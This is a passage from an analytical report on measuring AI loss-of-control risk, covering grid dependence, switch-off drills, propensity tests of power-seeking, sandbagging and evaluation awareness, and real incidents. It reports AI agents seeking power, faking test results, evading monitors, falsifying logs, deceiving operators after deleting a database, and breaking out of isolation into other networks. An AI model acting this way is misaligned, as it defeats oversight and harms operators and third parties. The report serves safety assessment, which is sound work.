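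A hypothetical grid delivers 10,000 megawatts and has 400 control functions, each of which is one thing an operator can change, such as the position of a circuit breaker or the output of a generator. The AI system can read all 400, recommends changes to 120, and can change 20 without human approval. It can therefore change 5% of the functions on its own, but those 20 functions affect 1,800 megawatts, or 18% of the power delivered. Reporting both shares prevents the utility from understating the AI's control by listing hundreds of trivial functions, which would lower only the share by count.

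The utility holds an unannounced drill to measure how long it takes to restore manual control. Staff notice the simulated fault after 4 minutes, cut off the AI's access after 10, and finish checking the equipment and resetting it by hand after 60. Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly a fault spreads. If an overloaded line would start to shut down neighbouring lines after 15 minutes, staff would regain control 45 minutes too late.

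CISA recommends failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or to manual operation. If the grid's older automatic controls take over within seconds, taking an hour to reach full manual control may be acceptable. The assessor should therefore record both the time to switch to conventional automation and the time to reach full manual control. CISA also warns that where AI acts directly on equipment, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, so the assessor should measure both times from when the fault begins.

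Suppose running this grid by hand takes 24 people on each 12-hour shift, or 48 a day. The utility has 60 available staff who have practised manual operation within the past year. Two years later, some have retired, and the utility has replaced them with people who have only worked with the AI.

| Measurement | Now | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Functions the AI can change without approval | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
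| Share of power those functions affect | 18% | 18% |
| Time to restore full manual control | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Trained staff available, compared with those needed | 60 for 48 posts (125%) | 36 for 48 posts (75%) |

The AI's permissions have not changed, but the utility can no longer fill a quarter of the posts it would need to run the grid without the AI. An assessor who looked only at permissions would miss this. Averaging the rows would be a mistake, because a fast switch to manual control is of no use if too few people can then operate the grid.

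Manual operation also has to last until the AI system is safe to use again or the utility has replaced it. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November on a survey by the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, in which 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. If cleaning up a compromised system took five days, a plant that could run by hand for only two would stand idle for the other three. These are respondents' own estimates, and Zorz's headline contrasts the confidence of security chiefs with the doubts of their engineers. An assessor should ask the engineers, and preferably watch a drill.

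Drills can also overstate how well staff can run the grid without AI. If the control room switches off the AI that operates breakers but keeps using AI demand forecasts, staff are still relying on AI during the test. A drill on a mild spring afternoon also shows little about how staff would manage on a winter evening when demand peaks.

### Services that can no longer run without AI

The same measurements can reveal passive loss of control. For each essential service, the assessor asks whether the service would run normally, run at reduced capacity or stop if its AI were off for a set period, such as a week.

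Suppose a region has 50 essential services. Thirty don't use AI for anything important, 12 could run normally without it, six would have to cut back, and two, or 4%, would stop. If those two are electricity and telecommunications, and 35 of the others would fail without them once their backup supplies ran out, then losing AI would directly or indirectly stop 37 of the 50, or 74%. An assessor who sends each service a separate questionnaire would find only the 4%.

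Dependence on AI can deepen without any new decision to use it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need during a failure. Stewart and colleagues describe another cause in the electricity sector. Data centres' power demand varies with how much computing their users want, which utilities find harder to predict than demand driven by weather or time of day. Utilities adopt AI tools to cope with the resulting complexity, so AI is "both the cause and solution" of the problem. Stewart and colleagues fear that people may become used to not understanding the grid on which AI depends.

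Bringing back the old staff and procedures might not restore control, because the grid has changed since they ran it. A switch-off test should use the present load and network, and utilities should repeat it as those change. CISA's advice to keep people involved in important decisions helps because it keeps them trained for an emergency.

People can depend on a technology and still control it. Hospitals have depended on electricity for a century and can still repair, replace and regulate the supply. The danger is greater when a service depends on AI and its operators can't correct or replace the particular system they use. The assessor should therefore ask how long it would take to switch to a different model from a different company. If it would take a day, the operators depend on AI in general but can still replace any one system. A quick switch is less reassuring if the alternative products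 all run on the same underlying model, or if every supplier's model has the same fault.

### Is physical reach necessary?

IMD argues that an AI system with no means of acting on the world "poses a limited risk", however clever and independent it is. The scope of this claim depends on what counts as acting on the world, which IMD calls execution. In one place IMD uses the word to mean the ability to perform physical tasks, but elsewhere it includes acting on social networks and manipulating markets.

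Read broadly, the claim is hard to dispute but not very reassuring. An AI system that can post messages, trade shares or send email can already execute plans, and millions of people use systems that do at least one of these. Read narrowly, the claim would be much more reassuring, because AI systems control few robots. One objection to the narrow reading is that network access, money and people persuaded to help may be enough without robots.

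That objection is about active loss of control. None of the six conditions in the escape scenario requires a robot, since a system that copies itself across rented computers needs only network access and a way to pay. It could then gain physical reach by breaking into industrial networks, as the Booz Allen agents did in the laboratory, or by hiring people. Barrett and colleagues likewise distinguish two routes to catastrophe. In one, people deliberately place AI in a critical system, such as a power grid or nuclear command, and then lose control of it. In the other, the AI spreads through many systems on its own. Low physical integration makes the first route less likely but does much less to prevent the second.

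The objection is weaker when applied to permanent loss of control. An AI system that works through networks and hired helpers still depends on chips that wear out and electricity from power stations, and people maintain both. Until machines can do that work, a system that wiped out or disabled humanity would soon destroy itself, so one that planned ahead and had the goal of surviving would have a reason not to.

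How long an AI could keep running without people depends on which part fails first. If 10% of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years. A grid without operators or fuel deliveries would probably fail much sooner, so electricity is the tighter limit. An assessor can gauge how close machines are to removing that limit by tracking the share of maintenance at power stations, data centres and chip factories that they complete without people. The 7,000 full-size humanoids that IFR counted as sold in 2025, many of which needed remote operators, suggest that this share is small. IMD reports that China is fast-tracking humanoids to maintain power grids and nuclear plants, and that Tesla is building a factory with a target of up to 10 million robots a year by 2027. That target is about 1,400 times the 2025 sales figure, so actual deliveries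 will be better evidence.

The argument from maintenance covers only strict loss of control, in which humanity dies out or is permanently disabled through an AI's own plan. It doesn't cover an AI that causes a catastrophe by mistake or that places no value on its own survival. It also doesn't cover one that keeps people alive and at work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. People would then have lost control even though they still maintained the power stations.

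AI's dependence on people does not protect against passive loss of control either. An AI's need for people to run the grid is a weaker safeguard when people also need the AI to run it, because switching off the AI would cut off their own electricity. The results of switch-off drills are much better evidence about this risk than the number of robots.

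## Testing whether AI systems act against their operators

Capability, autonomy and physical integration determine what an AI system could do to its operators. An assessor also needs to know how likely the system is to act against them, which can differ widely between equally capable systems. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro similar capability scores, but in simulated scenarios Gemini 3 Pro more often completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing.

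Developers can also change propensity with little effect on capability. When Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B on examples aimed at its worst tendencies, its failure rate in those scenarios fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general tests fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. An assessor who measured only capability would have missed this improvement, and would also miss a deterioration.

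### How a propensity test works

A propensity test needs a task, a conflict between the task and the operator's wishes, a chance to misbehave, and a comparison case without the conflict. Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a server where the only large files are audit logs that its operator wants to keep. Only the agent's own choice stops it from deleting the logs. In the comparison case, the server also holds old temporary files, and deleting those would free enough space.

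If the agent deletes logs in 9% of runs with the conflict and 6% without it, most of the deletions probably come from carelessness, and the conflict accounts for only about three percentage points. Chance could easily produce that gap with 100 runs of each version, but with 1,000 of each, it would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred experiments.

Huang and colleagues tested for self-preservation using dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer every time. They changed each dilemma so that this answer would threaten the model's survival, then counted how often the model switched. Because the rest of the dilemma stayed the same, the threat is the most likely reason for a switch.

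The model also has to be free to choose. If its instructions order it to delete the logs, the test measures obedience or skill.

### SysAdmin, a test of power-seeking

The SysAdmin benchmark of July 2026, which also produced the stop-order results described earlier, was designed mainly to measure power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task requires.

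The model acts as a system administrator and works through ten tasks in one long conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. At every turn it gives a command and its reasoning. It can complete every task without seeking power, but extra power might look useful. For example, one task is to create a user account that can only read log files, and a power-seeking model might also give itself permanent administrator access.

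Azarm and colleagues varied whether they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and whether they told it that they would review its work for shortcuts. Seven models each did ten runs of ten tasks under each of the four combinations, or 2,800 tasks in all.

An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%, as power-seeking. Human reviewers checked all 51 and disagreed about 11 of them. Azarm and colleagues then corrected for the judge's errors:

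true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

The judge correctly left alone 2,749 of 2,760 harmless tasks, a specificity of 99.6%. Its sensitivity, the share of real power-seeking that it caught, was put at 100%. The corrected rate is (0.0182 + 0.996 − 1) ÷ 0.996, or about 1.4%.

The sensitivity figure is the weak point because the reviewers checked only some of the 2,749 unflagged tasks and then assumed that all of them were harmless. They found no missed cases in the first 51 and then checked some more. Those 51 checks alone would be compatible with power-seeking in up to 5.7% of the unflagged tasks, four times the corrected rate, but the further checks narrow that range.

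| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Specification gaming, average score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.005 |

Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task, or its tests, without doing what the operator wanted. GPT-5 mini had the second-lowest rate of power-seeking but the highest gaming score. In one run it couldn't compile a database program, so it wrote a fake one that returned the answers the tests checked for. An assessor who tested only for power-seeking would have rated it among the safest of the seven models.

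Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest power-seeking rate and Grok 4 Fast the lowest, but both rates partly reflect ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks, and sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them unasked. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to the model hallucinating instructions. Grok 4 Fast completed at most 43% of its tasks and usually gave up on hard ones after four or five turns, before other models began to cheat. A more persistent successor with the same inclinations might behave worse.

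Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. When threatened with termination, it often went back to fix tasks it had failed, and wrote openly that it was doing so to get above 70%. The judge counted this as self-preservation, though many operators would welcome the fixes.

The threat didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks with neither message and seven of 700 with the threat alone. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if all the tasks were independent, so it doesn't show that threats make models behave better. Difficulty mattered more, with a rate of 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on those that took five or fewer, although Gemini's invented tasks may explain part of that difference.

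To check that the test could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 runs, and the judge flagged every one. This shows that the judge catches blatant cases, but the result is weaker evidence that it catches subtle ones. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model it was evaluating.

If a test finds no cases in 400 independent tasks, the true rate could still be about 0.75%. At that rate, an operator who ran 10,000 such tasks a day would see about 75 cases a day.

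### Recognising a test and acting on it

SysAdmin measures one tendency in depth, while Huang and colleagues measured many tendencies in 13 models as components of their loss-of-control score. They found a large gap between how well the models recognise their situation and how much they act on it.

| Aspect | What the tests involve | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The model has to identify which stage of development or use it is in, and whether its environment contains a monitor | 0.71 |
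| Sandbagging | Testers compare the model's accuracy when a high score seems unwelcome with its accuracy otherwise | 0.18 |
| Sabotage | The model gets a risky task together with a strategy for interfering with its monitor | 0.21 |

Sandbagging and sabotage varied much more between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong situational awareness but rarely acted against monitoring, while Gemini 3 Pro did so much more often. A model that recognises a monitor therefore doesn't necessarily work against it. Huang and colleagues suggest that alignment training may explain much of the difference between models.

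But the three averages are not on a common scale, so they don't show that models are about four times as aware as they are deceptive. A model that guessed at random among four stages of development would be right a quarter of the time, while a model that never sandbagged would have no gap in accuracy. The sabotage tests give the model a strategy, so their score is closer to a measure of capability than of propensity.

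Sandbagging also undermines the capability measurements. Suppose a developer requires stricter safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model that could score 70% but drops 18 points when it recognises the test would score 52%, so the developer would not apply the stricter safeguards.

The scores for misaligned motives also need careful interpretation. Many models scored around 0.50 or higher for pro-AI bias, but in one of the two tests used for that score, the model chooses between an AI and an equally competent human. A model with no preference would pick the AI about half the time.

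A comparison within the same model is easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues ran three Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning raised their average motive scores by 18 to 33%. One model went from 0.29 to 0.39. The increase was largest for pro-AI bias, which is only indirectly linked to acting against an operator. Still, a result with reasoning switched off may not hold once a customer switches it on, so the assessor should test the setting that people will use. Azarm and colleagues used each provider's default level of reasoning and list this as a limitation.

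### Evaluation awareness

The main weakness of propensity tests is that a system may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

This complicates a good result from OpenAI's recent models. After its agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI built a honeypot, a test that plants a tempting opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI gave models a very hard or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0%.

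Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. The model may be better behaved, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", the newsletter Transformer reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

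OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but the new one more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone don't show this, but the same score is less reassuring when the model is more aware of being tested.

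A model's awareness of being tested affects the result only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI distinguishes *metagaming*, where a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, from *oversight gaming*, where it acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful. A model may note that a scenario looks artificial and still behave as it otherwise would have.

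Anthropic tries to measure that link by examining the model's internal workings. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or nothing in Anthropic's report about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the misbehaviour rates up or down.

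### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. A safe system would pass the test 95% of the time. A dangerous one would detect the test 75% of the time and always pass when it did. When it didn't, it would pass 20% of the time, so its overall pass rate would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 80%.

After a pass, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system is dangerous:

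(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 8.6%

The assessor's suspicion has barely moved. It would have fallen much further if the dangerous system never recognised the test.

| How often the dangerous system recognises the test | Its pass rate | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 75% of the time | 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
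| Almost always | 95% | 10% | 10% |

A failure still triples the suspicion in the middle row, so assessors should not discard a test just because models sometimes recognise it.

Repeating the test may not help, because a system that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. If the results were independent, ten passes would lower the suspicion that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. Suppose instead that 80% of dangerous systems recognise every test and pass all ten, and the rest fail at least once. A safe system that fails each test 5% of the time by accident would pass all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Ten straight passes would then raise the suspicion from 10% to about 13%. Real systems won't fit this pattern so neatly, but a perfect record on many similar tests can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

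It also helps to report how many runs showed no sign that the model knew it was being tested. If a model never misbehaves in 100 runs but shows this awareness in 41 of them, only 59 are evidence of how it behaves when unaware. The upper limit on its misbehaviour rate rises from about 3% to 5%. The real limit may be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the scenarios it recognises may be the ones with the strongest incentives to misbehave.

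### Do contrived scenarios provoke misbehaviour?

Critics of propensity tests also raise the opposite problem, that a contrived scenario may provoke behaviour that would never occur in normal use. Language models readily take on roles, so a model whose instructions describe a ruthless struggle between machines may act ruthlessly because that appears to be what the user wants.

This objection applies to some of Huang and colleagues' scenarios. In one, the agent's instructions told it to keep a forbidden copy of malicious code before deleting the original. In another, the instructions described shutting down rivals as a normal part of competing for resources, and Gemini 3 Pro then ended other programs to free up memory. Such scenarios are useful for testing whether a model will go along with bad instructions, but they provide little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

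A failure in a test like that can be as uninformative as a pass in a test that the system can recognise as a test. If a dangerous system would fail 60% of the time and a safe one 40%, a failure raises the estimated probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to only about 14%.

The objection has less force where models misbehave on ordinary tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer, although nobody had threatened it or told it to play a villain. METR adds that its prompts can also influence cheating rates, so even this result partly reflects the setup.

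Unusual scenarios also occur in real use when enough people use a system. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of cases when its instructions conflict sharply, and such a conflict arises in one task out of 100,000. At 10 million tasks a day, the model would misbehave 30 times a day. To estimate everyday behaviour from the 30% rate, an assessor also needs to know how often the conflict arises, which must come from records of actual use.

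### Evidence that would separate the two

Test results look too reassuring when an AI system recognizes that it is being tested, and too alarming when the scenario is contrived. Testers can find out which effect is larger by changing one feature of a scenario at a time.

| Change | If recognition hides misbehaviour | If contrivance provokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that this is a test | Misbehaviour falls | It stays level or rises |
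| Make the details realistic but keep the conflict | It rises | It falls |
| Remove instructions that push towards misbehaviour | It changes little | It falls sharply |
| Replay real tasks in a sandbox | It is higher than in the artificial test | It is lower |

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried the first change on a honeypot in which models often cheated. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, although its rate on most of the honeypots was close to zero.

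This fits the idea that tests miss some of Fable 5.2's misbehaviour because the model recognises them as tests. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line saying that testers would review the work for shortcuts may have acted as a reminder to behave well rather than as a clue that this was a test. A control could instead tell the agent that its work will go straight to a paying customer. If that cut cheating just as much, the model would probably be responding to the reminder. In SysAdmin, the line about testers made almost no difference to power-seeking, with 15 flagged tasks against 14.

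Replaying real tasks avoids much of the artificiality. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent, and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is much smaller than the fall from 48% to 0% in the honeypot. The difference could arise because the model recognised the honeypot as a test, or because training fixed the particular fault the honeypot tests for while leaving others in place. Including the honeypot's conflict in replayed tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

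Both effects can occur in the same model. It might behave well in a crude honeypot because it recognises the test, and badly in a dramatic role-play because it is following the script. An assessor should therefore report results by scenario rather than average them into a single propensity rate.

### Misbehaviour that monitors miss

The misbehaviour rates measured in these tests include only detected cases, so the measured rate can fall while the true rate rises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs and the monitor catches 70% of cases, giving a measured rate of 1.4%. If its successor misbehaves in 3% of runs but the monitor catches only 40% of cases, the measured rate falls to 1.2%.

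Monitoring appears to be getting harder. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitor noticing, and it sometimes got past the monitor on sabotage tasks. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at this in some tests. These results show what the models can do when told to, but don't show that they hide things unprompted.

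Forkast reports that monitors that look only at actions did better with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling a monitor what to look for also helps. When Huang and colleagues told their monitor about Qwen3.5-27B's known weaknesses, the failure rate fell from 32% to 30% overall, and from 48% to 37% in scenarios where agents compete.

Assessors can measure a monitor's catch rate by mixing staged cases of misbehaviour into ordinary logs and counting how many it flags. They should repeat this for each new model and publish the catch rate next to the misbehaviour rate. Some of the staged cases need to be subtle, because a monitor that catches every blatant case, as SysAdmin's judge did, may still miss the behaviour that matters most.

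## Reading real incidents as warnings

Real incidents avoid one weakness of laboratory tests, since no tester designed them to provoke a model. But assessors learn only about incidents that somebody notices and reports, and explanations are easy to fit to them afterwards.

The intelligence method that IST borrowed guards against the second problem because analysts list their indicators before they look for indications (evidence that a listed behaviour has occurred). They can also decide in advance how to respond to an indication, so nobody has to work this out during a crisis.

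### IST's six levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sort indications into six levels.

| Level | Name | What places an assessment there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or signs that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
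| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms and corrections fail, with harm at scale; and/or a system has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects that spread across connected systems or infrastructure |

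In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) with the framework's authors, Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse what is happening.

In the section "Where might we be today?" of their February 2026 report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to take a formal position on which level the world had reached. But they describe an incident in real use, and their Level 1 covers only research and controlled tests, so by their definitions the world was already at Level 2 or higher.

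### The database deletion of 2025

In that incident, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the assistant then created fake user records designed to pass validation checks and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion, which delayed the recovery. They write only that the deception eventually came to light. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, add that the case first became public on the social network X, and that the attention forced Replit to update its agent.

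The deletion fits Level 2 because it was an isolated incident in real use. But IST counts three indicators in it, which is more than Level 3 requires and enough to meet one of the signs of Level 4.

The count of three depends on why the assistant made up the records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think it was hiding its mistake to avoid correction. But language models also invent data for reasons other than concealment, and it is hard to tell the two apart from a log of the assistant's actions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors in their own work. An assessor who applied that stricter rule might count only one indicator, or none.

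### The July 2026 intrusion

The second case is much better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

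People noticed signs of trouble several times before they understood what was happening. The dates come from the blog post and the technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
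| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to a security test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected an AI agent on its servers | It stopped the activity and announced the intrusion |
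| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a separate investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, so there is no comparable outside account of the May signals or the later break-in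 to OpenAI's own network.

The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fake a pass. OpenAI adds that the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to get around. Anyone who classified the incident in July would have had to revisit their reasoning at the end of August.

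### Where the levels leave room for dispute

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 6 August 2026) places the July intrusion at Level 2, along with incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The written criteria could also support a higher level.

| Sign of Level 4 | Database deletion | July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread incidents in real use | No | Doubtful: one incident, but about 700 agents |
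| Three or more indicators in one case | Yes, on IST's reading | IST named two: unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation |
| Strategic concealment | Yes, if the fake records were meant to hide the deletion | Disputed |
| Measurable harm | Yes | Yes |
| Actively undermines safety mechanisms | Partly: it ignored the freeze | Yes: agents defeated the isolation controls |
| People could no longer reverse it (Verma's test) | No | No |

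The first four signs are separated only by semicolons, so it's unclear whether one is enough or all four must be present. They also measure different things. "Widespread" describes frequency, the number of indicators describes a single case, and concealment describes behaviour. Harm depends partly on luck and the victim's defences, so a skilful attempt at deception that does no harm could matter more for loss of control than an expensive accident.

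Concealment is the hardest to judge. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications. In every case they saw where an agent gave its reasons, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. People rely on the same records to supervise agents, so a falsified record weakens oversight even if the agent was only cheating on a test. IST's August rating came before this finding.

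The UK case fits Level 2 even less well. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. IST itself found three indicators in this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safety filters, and that some of its prompts were misconfigured. Those conditions help explain the behaviour, but IST's criteria don't lower the level because of them.

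Verma's reversibility test gives the clearest boundary. Neither case reaches Level 4 by that test, because people stopped both. The July intrusion fits Level 3 better than Level 2, because it combined two indicators and because IST found the same pattern, unauthorised resource acquisition, in models from two companies. However, people may learn only afterwards whether an incident was reversible. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents were moving through OpenAI's network before its staff understood the threat, and nobody could have said with confidence that the agents could be stopped.

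It is also unclear whether a level describes an incident, a system or the world. If one incident sets the level for the world, the level can never fall. An assessor can avoid this by counting only recent incidents, such as those from the past 12 months. Recording each sign separately also lets readers apply their own rule.

### A count of incidents in the wild

Counting incidents seems more objective than assigning levels. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which counts cases that people post on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who work there, describe how they built the count:

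1. They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with scheming or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or of related behaviour. A total of 895 posts scored at least 5 out of 9.
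4. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, they had 698 incidents.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, meaning the evidence was clear but incomplete, the behaviour was minor, or there was some doubt about credibility. None scored 9 and one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer after the maintainer rejected it. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not called for anything like this.

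| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The rise in reports is better supported than the total of 895. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts, where it agreed with two experts' joint scores slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to reveal a rare error. If Claude wrongly passed only 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, that would produce about 370 false reports, or two-fifths of the total. At a constant error rate, however, false reports would grow only as fast as the number of posts, which rose 1.7-fold, so they can't explain a 4.9-fold rise in reports.

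More recent totals are harder to interpret. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June figure. The paper had counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the method changed, July was about level with that earlier period, and the doubling followed a low count in June. Eastern Eye (2026) reports a total of more than 1,600 incidents for 2026.

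### Why counts mislead

More use produces more incidents even if the systems don't change. If incidents rise from 60 to 300 while agent use rises from 10 million tasks to 100 million, the rate halves from six incidents per million tasks to three. The rate is the better guide to whether systems have become more likely to misbehave. The count still matters, because with 300 incidents there are five times as many chances for one to become serious.

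Reporting can change too. The number of published incidents is roughly

amount of use × incidents per use × share that people notice and report

so growth in the count is the product of growth in all three. If agent use tripled over the five months and people became 1.7 times as likely to report what they saw, those two changes would multiply the count by 5.1, slightly more than the whole observed rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more use or more attention could be part of the explanation. They compared incidents with discussion of AI, which is only a rough substitute for a measure of use.

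Incident counts rarely come with the total number of cases examined. After the July intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That is about four in 100,000. But Claude could reach the internet only in runs where a configuration mistake allowed it, so the rate should be calculated among those runs. If there were 2,000 of them, for example, the rate would be 0.3%, about 70 times as high.

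Anyone counting incidents should also state the unit. The July intrusion can be counted as one incident, 700 attacking agents, or about 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reports that the state sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the July breach.

Companies that disclose more incidents will look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts are weak evidence of which company's models behave worse, and no evidence about companies that publish no such reports. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI introduced a new way of reporting misalignment in September and disclosed six more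 incidents. A jump in OpenAI's numbers after that month could reflect the new policy rather than a change in its models' behavior.

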